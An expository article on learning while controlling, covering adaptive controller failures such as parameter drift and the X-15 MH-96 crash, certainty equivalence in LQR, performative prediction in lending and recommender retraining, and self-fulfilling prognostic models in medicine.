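Probing has to continue for as long as the controller continues to learn. A controller that tracks a changing system gives less weight to old data, so the results of a single early experiment fade. Persistent excitation is the condition that the signals remain informative. Let φ(t) be the vector (x(t), u(t)). The signals are persistently exciting if some window length N and some number α > 0 exist such that, for every starting time t,

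φ(t)φ(t)ᵀ + … + φ(t+N−1)φ(t+N−1)ᵀ ≥ αI

where I is the identity matrix. The inequality means that every combination of the parameters leaves a trace of some minimum size in every window. Under the rule u = −x, all the vectors φ point in the same direction, so raising a and b by equal amounts leaves no trace at all.

Without persistent excitation, small disturbances can push the estimates a long way with no visible effect on control. Engineers call this parameter drift. Suppose the controller in the example has reached the ideal gain of 1.2 and forgotten its older data. The recent data show only that a − 1.2b is close to zero. If noise makes this quantity appear to be 0.02, the recommended gain, a/b, becomes 1.2 + 0.02/b. With b estimated at 1, the gain shifts by a harmless 0.02. But if the estimate of b has drifted down to 0.01, the same error raises the gain to 3.2, and deviations then double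 at every step.

While a system runs quietly, an adaptive controller's estimates can drift until the system begins to swing widely. These swings provide information that can correct the estimates and calm the system, after which the drift resumes. Engineers call these recurring outbreaks bursting. A long quiet period is therefore weak evidence that the controller has learned the right model.

### Stability proofs and neglected dynamics

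In the late 1970s, control theorists proved that several adaptive controllers, which adjust their own gains until the system follows a reference model, are stable. The proofs assumed that the designer knew the system's relative degree, roughly the number of integrations between a command and its effect on the output, and an upper limit on the system's complexity. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) argues that no physical system meets these assumptions exactly, because every real system has fast dynamics that the model omits.

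They traced the danger to the rule that adjusts the gains. In the simplest version, each gain changes at a rate equal to the tracking error multiplied by a measured signal. If both contain an oscillation at the same frequency, with amplitudes A and C and a phase difference of θ, their product has an average value of

½ A C cos θ

The gain accumulates the average product of the error and the measured signal, so it drifts without limit unless that average is zero. A disturbance at the system's output enters both, so the drift rate grows with the square of the disturbance's size. Halving the disturbance makes the failure take four times as long but does not prevent it.

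In the main simulations, the controller was designed for a first-order system, but the true system also had a heavily damped response about 15 times as fast as the modelled part. The simulations varied the command signal and the disturbance.

| Command signal | Output disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Instability |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | None | No instability observed |
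| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Instability |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | Output appears to settle, then a gain drifts until the system becomes unstable |
| 0 | 3.0 | Output settles with a constant error for a long time, then becomes unstable |

At 16.1 radians per second, the system's response lags by half a cycle, so the corrections reinforce the oscillation they should cancel. The failures in the last two rows do not depend on a particular frequency. With a constant command, none of the systems that Rohrs and colleagues analysed could counteract the drift at any disturbance frequency they tested. Filtering the signals did not solve the problem either.

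In a 1983 version of the paper, Rohrs and colleagues concluded that existing adaptive algorithms "cannot be used with confidence in practical designs". By 1985, they had narrowed this conclusion, warning against using the algorithms exactly as published and recommending them only where a "safety net", such as a switch to a stable backup controller, was available. They also acknowledged research showing that enough excitation could restore stability, but cautioned that the resulting system might tolerate only a tiny modelling error.

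Karl Johan Åström, a leading researcher in adaptive control, gave a different explanation in a commentary printed with the paper. A constant command excites the system in only one way, so it can determine only one parameter, and the controller was adjusting two. The parameters could end up anywhere along a curve and drift along it until the gains were too large for the neglected dynamics. A sinusoidal command would determine both parameters if it were slow enough to avoid the neglected dynamics and strong enough to outweigh the noise. Åström advised engineers not to "fit a model to bad data". When they cannot choose the command, he recommended that they monitor the excitation and, if it is too weak, add perturbations or switch off the adaptation.

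Åström's account explains why the simulations failed, but the practical objection remains, because many controllers exist to hold something constant and can satisfy his condition only by disturbing it. Engineers later modified the adjustment rules. For example, a dead zone stops the updates when the error is small enough to be noise, and leakage pulls each gain back towards a default value. A timeline by the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) places a series of such modifications after Rohrs's example and describes adaptive control as widely used in industry.

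### The X-15 crash of 1967

The best-known accident involving an adaptive controller happened well before this debate and through a different mechanism. On 15 November 1967, an X-15, an American rocket-powered research aircraft launched in the air from a B-52 bomber, broke up, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. It was the third of the three X-15s built and the only one with the MH-96, an adaptive flight control system made by Honeywell. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls this the only aerospace flight accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

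The MH-96 adjusted its gain without fitting a model of the aircraft. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), it raised the gain until the controls began to oscillate at the edge of instability, and lowered it when the oscillation exceeded a preset level. The oscillation therefore served as a continuous probe of how strongly the control surfaces were acting on the aircraft. That effect varied enormously because the X-15 flew from dense air to altitudes with almost none. The system flew 65 times, and NASA judged it better for flights out of the atmosphere than the fixed-gain systems on the other two X-15s.

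However, large or rapid pilot commands could saturate the electronics and mask the oscillation frequencies that the gain changer monitored. NASA reports that the gain changer then raised the gain beyond the stable limit. On two flights, saturation briefly left the aircraft uncontrollable in roll. The same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so a saturated demand in one axis could use up the control available for the other.

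The fatal flight began to go wrong before any such instability, according to Barshi, Statler and Orr's *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, the motor of an experimental probe on the wingtip began to arc, causing an electrical disturbance that lasted almost three minutes. Nobody had required environmental tests of this equipment because it was not considered critical to flight. Malfunction lights came on, Adams reported losing the pitch and roll dampers, and the aircraft slowly yawed to the right. Ground control repeatedly told him that the flight looked good. When he switched to manual control of the small rockets that steered the aircraft in thin air, he apparently forgot to disengage the MH-96. His main attitude display was in a mode that pilots used only occasionally, and Barshi and colleagues find evidence that he responded to it as if it were in the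 normal mode.

*The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) reports that the aircraft entered a spin at about 230,000 feet. After three revolutions, Adams came out of the spin in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second, and the aircraft broke up 17 seconds after that.

The sources differ on how directly the controller caused the break-up. The 1971 NASA report attributes it to a loss of damping and effective control, which let the motions left over from the spin continue until they exceeded the aircraft's structural limits. Barshi and colleagues blame structural loads from oscillations that the controller induced, and judge that disengaging it would probably have prevented them. NASA's short public account also attributes the onset of the oscillation to the adaptive system.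 In all three accounts, the MH-96 did not start the emergency, but it played a central part in making the accident fatal after Adams had recovered from the spin. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted the mission when the malfunctions appeared.

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the flight with a reconstruction of the MH-96 and a modern adaptive controller designed to account for saturation. They modelled the electrical fault as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness on one control surface. The simulated MH-96 lost control, while the modern controller completed the manoeuvre. This supports the view that the MH-96's design was at fault, rather than adaptation in general. It doesn't show that the modern controller would have saved Adams, because the 80 per cent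 figure is an assumption and the simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking manoeuvre or his recovery from the spin.

### How well near-separation can work

Despite these failures, controllers don't need a far more elaborate treatment of uncertainty in one important class of problems. This class includes LQG and the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the version of LQG in which the controller measures the state directly. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) shows that when certainty equivalence is used with linear dynamics estimated from data, the shortfall from optimal performance grows with the square of the model error in both problems. For an earlier method that explicitly allowed for model uncertainty, the guaranteed limit on this shortfall grew in proportion to the error, so certainty equivalence has the better guarantee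 when errors are small.

In the scalar example, certainty equivalence works well when the error in the gain is small, but not when it is large. If the gain is off by 0.1 from its ideal value of 1.2, the variance of the deviation rises by about 1 per cent. An error of 0.2 raises it by 4 per cent and an error of 0.5 by 33 per cent, but an error of 1 makes the system unstable.

The remaining question is how to learn the model while controlling the system. Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, proved that certainty equivalence with simple random probing achieves the best possible growth of regret, here the total extra cost compared with a controller that knows the system. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret after T steps is proportional to

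√(d_u² d_x T)

where d_u is the number of inputs and d_x the number of state variables. Running the controller four times as long only doubles the regret, so the average loss per step tends to zero. Doubling the number of inputs also doubles the regret.

A rough calculation explains the square root. If the probe has variance s², probing for T steps adds about s²T to the total loss. The squared error in the estimate of b is about 1/(s²T), so acting on the estimate for T steps adds about 1/s². The sum is smallest when s² is 1/√T, which makes the total 2√T. Leaving other constants aside, that is 200 over 10,000 steps, or 0.02 per step, and 0.002 per step over a million. If the engineer already knew b, they could estimate a from ordinary operation, without a probe. The loss at step t would then shrink roughly as 1/t, and the total would grow only with the logarithm of T.

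A controller that acts on its best estimate and adds noise that fades on a fixed schedule is the strongest case for keeping learning and control almost separate. It never calculates the value of information, yet its performance is within constant and logarithmic factors of the optimum, which is intractable to compute.

The guarantee requires a linear system that the controller measures fully, random disturbances that are independent over time, and a known quadratic cost. It also requires an initial controller that already keeps the system stable, so the engineer must have ruled out the disastrous models before learning starts. Rohrs's simulations fall outside these assumptions because the true system was not among the models the controller could fit. The more recent examples from Sattar and colleagues showed that the conditions on sensing matter too. Simchowitz and Foster ask whether simple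 exploration is optimal for a broader class of problems or whether LQR is "a fluke", and whether a version that required robustness would need more sophisticated methods.

The guarantee also assumes that a and b stay fixed, which is why the controller can probe less and less as its estimates improve. When the dynamics keep changing, as they do for an aircraft descending into thicker air, old measurements become less useful. The controller then has to keep probing, and its loss per step does not fall to zero.

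## Predictions that change the outcomes they predict

When a high-risk rating raises a borrower's interest rate, it makes default more likely. The lender's action then changes the quantity its model predicts, which breaks the second condition under which separating learning from decision-making is harmless. The controllers in the previous section changed a system's state, but not the parameters they had to learn.

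Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) named this problem and formalized it in *Performative Prediction*. A performative prediction can be self-fulfilling, like the lender's, or self-negating, as when drivers crowd onto a road because an app predicted it would be quick. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give medical examples of both: predictions of death that lead doctors to withdraw treatment, and predictions of readmission that prompt preventive care.

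Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, recounts that the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because publishing a forecast could make it false. In 1954, Herbert Simon, as well as Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to prove that a forecast can influence events and still come true, but they did not show how to find such a forecast.

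### The distribution map

Perdomo and colleagues use a distribution map, D(θ), to describe how the world reacts to a model. Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and D(θ) is the distribution of features and outcomes that appears when the lender uses that model. In ordinary supervised learning, D(θ) is the same for every θ. The lender doesn't know the map, but it can sample from D(θ) by deploying the model and waiting for the results. D(θ) depends only on the current model and not on earlier ones, so the same model must produce the same distribution whenever the lender deploys it.

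Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss of model θ on a case z, such as its squared error. Retraining then chooses

θ(t+1) = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ(t))

Each retrained model is the best one for the data that its predecessor produced. This is a separated system because the learner treats those data as fixed, even though deploying the new model will change them. A performatively stable model is one that retraining leaves unchanged, because no other model has a lower loss on the data that the stable model produces.

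### When retraining settles down

Whether retraining reaches a stable model depends on three quantities:

- Sensitivity, S, limits how far the data move. If the parameters change by one unit, the distribution moves by at most S units. The unit is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other.
- Smoothness, L, limits how much a change in the data affects the loss. If the data move by one unit, the gradient of the loss changes by at most L.
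- Strong convexity, γ, is the minimum curvature of the loss. The gradient grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from the best parameters.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a unique stable model if

ρ = S L / γ < 1

To see why, take two models, θ and θ′, and retrain from each to get G(θ) and G(θ′). On the data from θ′, the loss is at its minimum at G(θ′), so its gradient there is zero. (Limits on the parameters complicate this step but don't change the result.) On the data from θ, the gradient at the same point may not be zero, but only because the data differ. They differ by at most S|θ − θ′|, so the gradient is at most SL|θ − θ′|. By strong convexity, the gradient is also at least γ times the distance from G(θ′) to the minimum at G(θ). Therefore

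|G(θ) − G(θ′)| ≤ ρ |θ − θ′|

Each round of retraining shrinks the distance between any two models to at most ρ times what it was. Retraining doesn't change a stable model, so every other model gets closer to it. Ten rounds cut the distance to less than a thousandth of its original size if ρ is 0.5, but can leave 35 per cent of it if ρ is 0.9.

Perdomo and colleagues also gave examples in which retraining never settles because one assumption fails.

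| What fails | Example | Result of retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Strong convexity | The loss is yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome y is Sθ | θ alternates between −1 and 1, however small S is, unless it starts at 0 |
| Smoothness | The loss has a kink, so a small change in the data can move the best θ a long way | θ alternates between two distant values |
| ρ < 1 | The loss is squared error, and the outcome is 1 + Sθ with S at least 1 | θ grows without limit from a start at 0 |
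| Any finite limit on sensitivity | The loss is squared error, and the outcome jumps from 1 to 0 when θ reaches one half | θ alternates between 0 and 1, and no stable model exists |

The examples show that the theorem needs each of its assumptions, but a particular system may converge without them. In a simulation based on real credit data, Perdomo and colleagues let applicants adjust two features to lower their predicted risk of default. Retraining settled close to the best possible model when applicants reacted weakly and oscillated when they reacted strongly. The applicants' reactions followed a formula, so the simulation illustrates the theory but does not measure how real applicants behave.

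### Stable models and best-performing models

A stable model is the best one for its own data, but another model might do better on the data that it would produce. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it minimises the performative risk:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

The parameters now appear twice, because changing them changes both the predictions and the data.

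Their example is a biased coin, which can be restated as a shop that predicts whether visitors will buy. Half the visitors are keen and half are casual. If the predictions had no influence, 70 per cent of the keen visitors and 30 per cent of the casual ones would buy. But the shop promotes its products more to visitors with higher predictions, which moves the actual rate up or down by 2 points for every 10 points the prediction is above or below 50 per cent. The table shows three models, whose predictions for casual visitors mirror those for keen ones.

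| Model | Prediction for keen visitors | Share of them who buy | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted before deployment | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Performatively stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Performatively optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

Retraining moves the prediction from 70 per cent to 74, then to 74.8, and on towards 75. The optimal model's predictions are wrong for both groups, but it has the lowest error because exaggerating the difference between the groups pushes their purchase rates further from 50 per cent, the hardest rate to predict. Retraining would undo this, because the purchase rate in the shop's data would be 76.7 per cent, not the predicted 83.3.

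To find the optimal model, a learner has to account for how its predictions will change the data, so its learning is joined with decision-making. If accuracy is its only goal, it can reach that goal more fully by making people more predictable.

The gap between stable and optimal models is small if the effects are weak. Perdomo and colleagues show that it is at most 2KS/γ, where K limits how fast the loss changes with the data. Stable models are also easier to recognise. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that a lender can check stability by fitting a new model to its current data. To confirm that a model is optimal, the lender would have to know how every other model would perform on the data it would produce.

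### Predicted watch time and strong feedback

The convergence theorem covers only weak effects, but a recommender system can influence behaviour strongly. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers a platform that predicts how long visitors will watch a video and displays videos with high predictions more prominently. If the current prediction is f(t), the average watch time is

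α f* + β f(t)

The first term is the stable signal, the part of watch time that does not depend on the model. Hardt suggests that f* could represent the video's quality. The second term is the feedback from the platform's own prediction.

The platform retrains by minimising squared error plus a penalty, δ times the square of the prediction. The penalty shrinks the best prediction from the average watch time to that average divided by 1 + δ, so

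f(t+1) = (α f* + β f(t)) / (1 + δ)

The table follows this recursion in minutes, with α and f* both equal to 1 and a first prediction of 0.

| Round | β = 0.5, δ = 0 | β = 1.5, δ = 0 | β = 1.5, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 4.75 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 8.13 | 1.37 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 113 | 1.89 |
| Limit | 2 | None | 2 |

Without a penalty, each round of retraining multiplies any error in the prediction by β, so the error shrinks when β is 0.5 and grows when β is 1.5. A penalty of δ changes the factor to β/(1 + δ). When β is 1.5, a penalty of 1 reduces the factor to 0.75, and retraining converges.

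Of the two limits of 2, only the one for β = 0.5 is an accurate prediction, because visitors then watch for 2 minutes. In the last column, they watch for 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4 minutes, twice as long as predicted. The penalty achieves convergence by making the prediction too low. With β at 1.5 and no penalty, the only stable prediction is 1/(1 − 1.5), or −2 minutes, which is impossible.

Hardt's main claim is therefore about the order of the predictions rather than their size. Suppose video A has a quality of 1 and video B a quality of 2, but the platform starts by predicting 10 minutes for A and 0 for B. With β at 1.5 and a penalty of 1, the predictions approach 2 minutes for A and 4 for B, and B overtakes A in the seventh round. Without the penalty, A's lead grows every round.

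The stable signal makes this correction possible. If α were zero, the penalty would shrink all predictions towards zero, and their order would never change. The signal is whatever part of watch time the model does not influence, so if visitors watch sensational videos for longer wherever the platform displays them, retraining will converge on favouring them.

The ranking can also be wrong if some videos respond more to promotion than others. Suppose A has a quality of 1 and a β of 1.5, while B has a quality of 1.5 and a β of 0.5. With a penalty of 1, the predictions approach 2 for A and 1 for B, so the worse video ranks higher. A penalty above 2.5 would restore the right order, but the platform would need to know that the ranking was wrong.

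Hardt shows that the platform could find out by comparing successive rounds. In the last column of the table, the prediction rises by 0.5 and then by 0.375. The second rise is 0.75 times the first, and multiplying 0.75 by 1 + δ gives the feedback strength, 1.5. The platform can then subtract the feedback to recover the stable signal for each video. This calculation assumes exact averages and no other changes between rounds. If tastes also drift, the ratio no longer isolates the feedback.

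If only the order of the videos matters, the platform can instead rescale all its predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. Hardt proves that this recovers the direction of the stable signal from almost any start, however strong the positive feedback, as long as it is equally strong for every video. Each round multiplies the bound on the error by β/(α + β), where α is the weight on quality and β is the weight on the platform's own ranking. If α is 0.1 and β is 0.9, the bound takes about 22 rounds to fall by 90 per cent. With limited data, noise could hide such a weak signal for longer.

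### Thresholds and sudden jumps

Many institutions act only when a prediction crosses a threshold. Suppose a school district offers tutoring to students whose predicted chance of graduating is 70 per cent or less. In one group of students with identical records, 80 per cent would graduate with tutoring and 60 per cent without it.

Suppose a district tutors a group of students only when a model predicts that 70 per cent or fewer will graduate. If the model predicts 60 per cent, the group gets tutoring and 80 per cent graduate. Retraining on that year's data raises the prediction to 80, so the district withdraws the tutoring and only 60 per cent of the next year's group graduate. The predictions keep alternating between 60 and 80 with each retraining. No prediction is stable, because any prediction up to 70 leads to a graduation rate of 80 per cent and any higher prediction leads to a rate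 of 60.

The distribution map is discontinuous in this case because predictions of 70 and 70.1 per cent lead to outcomes 20 points apart, so its sensitivity is not finite. In a large population with varied records, a small change to the model may move only a few students across the threshold. The data as a whole then change steeply but continuously, though the sensitivity may still be too high for the convergence theorem. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence of a jump in graduation rates at the cutoff in Wisconsin's public schools.

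Training on all past years instead of only the latest one makes the predictions vary less. After rates of 80, 60 and 80 per cent, the average is 73.3, so the district stops the tutoring for a year. The average falls back to 70, and the tutoring resumes. The prediction gradually approaches 70, but the students still receive tutoring only every other year.

### Finding stable models when effects are strong

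A stable model may exist even when retraining fails to find it. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved that finding one is PPAD-complete when ρ is even slightly above 1, which makes it as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in a general game. They consider an efficient algorithm for such problems unlikely. They also proved that, in the worst case, the number of models any method must fit grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

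The problem remains PPAD-complete even when the loss is quadratic and the data respond linearly to the model. Hardt's recursion is linear too, and two rounds were enough to calculate its stable point, but the hard cases also limit the parameters, for example by requiring each to lie between 0 and 1. An algorithm must then work out which parameters end up at a limit. Each can be at the lower limit, at the upper limit or in between, so 20 parameters allow about 3.5 billion combinations.

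A stronger penalty can bring ρ below 1, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that it may eliminate the meaningful equilibria. In Hardt's simplest model, the penalty leaves the ranking intact because it rescales every prediction by the same factor, but the example of uneven feedback shows that this does not hold in general.

Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by letting an institution choose at random among several models for each prediction. They call such a mixture stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produced. In the tutoring example, a mixture of predictions close to 70 per cent is almost stable, because the district's data average 70 per cent.

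They show that no-regret algorithms, a large class of standard algorithms, produce stable mixtures automatically. An algorithm's regret is its total loss over T rounds minus the loss of the best single model, chosen in hindsight, on the same data. A no-regret algorithm's regret per round tends to zero, even if an adversary chooses each round's data after seeing the current model. People who react to a model can't be worse than such an adversary, so the guarantee holds for them too. If the institution then picks at random among the T models, its expected loss exceeds that of the best alternative by at most the regret divided by T, with random variation in the samples averaging out.

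This argument holds however people react, even if their behavior changes abruptly at a threshold. It applies to gradient descent if the loss is convex, and to retraining on all past data if the loss is strongly convex.

The disadvantage is the number of models that the institution must deploy. With gradient descent on a convex loss, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. Reducing it to 0.01 therefore takes about 10,000 deployments, leaving constants aside, which is more than 270 years at three deployments a month. In a second paper, Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, reduce the number to about

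d log(1/ε)

where d is the number of parameters and ε is the permitted gap. For 20 parameters and a gap of 0.01, this is about 92 deployments, or two and a half years. Their algorithm deploys a model, measures the gradient of the loss on the resulting data and uses it to rule out part of the remaining parameter space. Once it has narrowed the space enough, it calculates how often to use each of the models it has tried. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case when ε is below 1/d.

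The new formula gives fewer deployments than the old one only when the model is small. At a gap of 0.01, the limit is about 2,200 parameters. Both results require a convex loss, which neural networks generally lack. Farina and Perdomo show that for one non-convex loss, every mixture has a gap of at least 0.25.

With a mixture, two students with identical records may also receive different predictions. If ρ is at most 1, the institution can avoid this by averaging the parameters of the models in the algorithm's mixture, which gives a single stable model. If the effects are stronger, it may have to accept some randomness in its predictions.

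### Measured effects on online platforms

Several studies have measured how strongly platforms influence what people do. *Performative Power* (2022) draws on Narayanan and Kalyanam's 2015 study of search advertising. Using observational data, they estimated that showing an advertisement in the first slot instead of the second added 0.0048 clicks per impression, a 21 per cent increase over the second slot's average of 0.0233. In *An engine not a camera* (2024), Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt instead ran an experiment with a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results. They collected tens of thousands of clicks to isolate the effect of the arrangement.

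These studies measure how a display changes behaviour, but not how the changed behaviour alters the next model, so a 21 per cent increase in clicks is not an estimate of ρ or of Hardt's β. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) examines this second effect. In a large randomised experiment, a platform ran a temporary campaign to support content moderation. The campaign changed what users did, the recommender learned from the new behaviour, and the platform was more engaging even after the campaign ended. The researchers attribute this to the recommender because persuasion or novelty alone would not explain several of the results, including a change in the mix of content in users' feeds.

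If ρ were well below 1, the effect of a temporary disturbance would fade quickly with retraining. Strong feedback could explain why the campaign's effect lasted, but the campaign may also have given the recommender useful information by leading users to content that they liked and had rarely been shown. The paper proposes using such interventions for exploration. Greater engagement was not the campaign's aim, however, and the researchers describe the result as a social-good effort that backfired.

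### Stability and people's welfare

Once a model is stable, retraining no longer changes it. The system becomes easier to manage because its error rates stop shifting with each new model. But a stable model can still be uninformative, and it may leave people worse off.

Perdomo proved that a model can be stable and calibrated for every group, meaning that its predicted rates match the actual ones, and still have the highest possible performative risk. To see how this could happen, suppose a lender has two equally common kinds of borrower and sets interest rates according to its predictions.

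| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and actual repayment, first kind | 50% | 90% |
| Prediction and actual repayment, second kind | 50% | 10% |
| Expected squared error | 0.25 | 0.09 |

Under Model 1, the lender charges everyone the same high rate, and half of each kind of borrower repay. Under Model 2, it charges the first kind a low rate and the second kind a very high one. Each model exactly matches the data that result from using it, so retraining changes neither. Model 1 explains none of the variation between borrowers, but a lender using it sees no sign that another model would predict better. Model 2 is much more accurate, but total repayments are no higher, and defaults among the second kind of borrower rise from 50 to 90 per cent.

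Searching for the performatively optimal model does not solve this problem if the loss measures only accuracy. Suppose tutoring raises a group's graduation rate from 20 to 40 per cent, and the district offers it when the predicted rate is 30 per cent or less. A model that predicts 30 per cent gets the students tutoring and has an expected squared error of 0.25. A model that predicts 31 per cent denies them tutoring but has a lower error, 0.17, because graduation becomes rarer and therefore easier to predict.

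In *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design*, Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues (2024) found a similar conflict in a simulated collective-risk dilemma, a game in which everyone is in danger unless enough people contribute. The players trusted forecasts more if earlier ones had been accurate. Searching for stable, accurate forecasts was likely to minimise the players' total welfare, because a forecast that too few people will contribute can discourage contributions and so come true. The researchers found better compromises between accuracy and welfare, but had to assume they knew how the players behaved.

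One response is to add the desired outcome to the loss, so that training rewards higher graduation rates as well as accuracy. Perdomo notes that the framework allows this. But Fybish and Susnjak report the philosopher Donal Khosrowi's objection that letting values shape a model in this way can undermine its credibility.

Another response is to predict the outcome of each possible action. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that a lender could predict default at a given interest rate, so that raising the rate would no longer make the prediction wrong. The district could likewise estimate that 40 per cent of the group would graduate with tutoring and 20 per cent without. Those estimates stay correct whichever action the district takes, so it can decide whether the benefit justifies the cost without adjusting them. This works only if the district has data on both actions, which may require some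 exploration. It also fails if people change their records in response to the model, a problem Kehrenberg and colleagues consider harder to fix.

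## Accurate medical predictions that lead to harm

Hospitals use prognostic models, which estimate the chance of outcomes such as survival, to help decide who gets a treatment. Unlike a lender that refuses applicants, a hospital usually finds out what happened to every patient, so its records look complete. But they show each patient's outcome only under the treatment that patient received, so a model can become more accurate while patients do worse.

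### A rule that makes its own forecast come true

Suppose a hospital has two equally large groups of patients. Patients in group A survive 30 per cent of the time with a certain treatment and 10 per cent of the time without it. In the past, half of them got the treatment, depending on whether the equipment was available that day, so a model that ignores treatment predicts 20 per cent survival for group A. Patients in group B survive 60 per cent of the time with or without the treatment.

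The treatment is burdensome, so the hospital withholds it from anyone whose predicted survival is below 25 per cent. Nobody in group A gets it any more, and their survival falls to 10 per cent.

| | Before the rule | After the rule | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival, group A | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Actual survival, group A | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Predicted and actual survival, group B | 60% | 60% | 60% |
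| AUC | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Expected squared error | 0.200 | 0.170 | 0.165 |

The AUC here measures how well the model ranks survivors above patients who died, counting ties as half. It rises because the two groups' outcomes have moved further apart. The only warning sign is that the model overestimates group A's survival by 10 percentage points until the hospital retrains it. Retraining restores the model's calibration, but the new prediction of 10 per cent is still below the threshold, so the hospital keeps withholding the treatment.

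Of every 100 patients in group A, 90 now die. If the treatment never kills anyone who would otherwise live, 70 of those 90 would have died even with treatment, and the other 20 would have survived. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) calls a prophecy transformative if acting on it changes the outcome, as it did for the 20, and operative if it changes only how the outcome comes about. All 90 deaths look the same in the records, so doctors cannot use the records to tell which deaths the treatment would have prevented.

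### What ranking and calibration can reveal

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) work out when monitoring fails to detect such harm. They call a model and its treatment threshold self-fulfilling if the AUC stays the same or rises after deployment. They call the model harmful for a group if the group's outcomes are worse under the new treatment policy than the old one. The model in the example is both self-fulfilling and harmful.

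Their main example is a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to spare dying patients the side effects of radiotherapy, so it gives the treatment only to those with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner but respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds radiotherapy from the patients it would help most. Doctors use some real scores in a similar way. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, for instance, is meant to prevent overtreatment of patients with a poor outlook.

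The formal results cover one treatment, two groups of patients and a past policy of treating either everyone or no one. The new policy changes the treatment of only one group. The AUC rises if the groups' outcomes move apart and falls if they move closer together. The table shows what happens when the treatment helps both groups.

| Past policy | New policy | AUC | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|
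| Treat everyone | Treat only those with a good outlook | Rises | Harm to those with a poor outlook |
| Treat no one | Treat only those with a good outlook | Rises | Benefit to those with a good outlook |
| Treat everyone | Treat only those at high risk | Falls | Harm to those at low risk |
| Treat no one | Treat only those at high risk | Falls | Benefit to those at high risk |

The hospital therefore cannot tell from a change in the AUC whether using the model helped or harmed patients unless it also takes its past policy into account. High accuracy on past data does not rule out harm, because the results don't depend on that accuracy. In numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1. They also found that harmful self-fulfilling policies did not require extreme treatment effects. The opening example falls outside their assumptions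 because doctors had treated half of group A, but the mechanism is the same.

Their result on calibration follows from a short calculation. For each group,

change in survival = change in the share treated × effect of the treatment

In group A, the share of patients treated fell by 0.5 and the treatment raises survival by 20 points, so survival fell by 10 points. A model that was calibrated before deployment stays calibrated only if, for every group, the hospital treats the same share of patients as before or the treatment has no effect. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is not useful for treatment decisions.

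That conclusion applies only to the outcome the model predicts. If radiotherapy did nothing for some patients' survival, withdrawing it from them would leave the model calibrated and still spare them the side effects. The conclusion is also relative to the policy in place just before the model was deployed. In the opening example, the retrained model is calibrated before and after its deployment because the harmful rule was already in force.

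### When successful treatment makes a warning look false

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reviews self-fulfilling predictions and the opposite kind, where acting on a prediction prevents the predicted outcome. Its example of the first kind involves ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. A model predicts 9 per cent survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO only when predicted survival is above 10 per cent, so such patients don't get it and more of them die. After retraining, the model predicts 0 per cent survival. If ECMO technology improved in the meantime, the hospital would not find out that these patients could now benefit.

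Their second example is a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Suppose it predicts a 40 per cent risk for each of 100 patients. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and only 20 patients develop the problem. The model appears to have predicted twice the true risk, although it correctly predicted the risk without the extra treatment.

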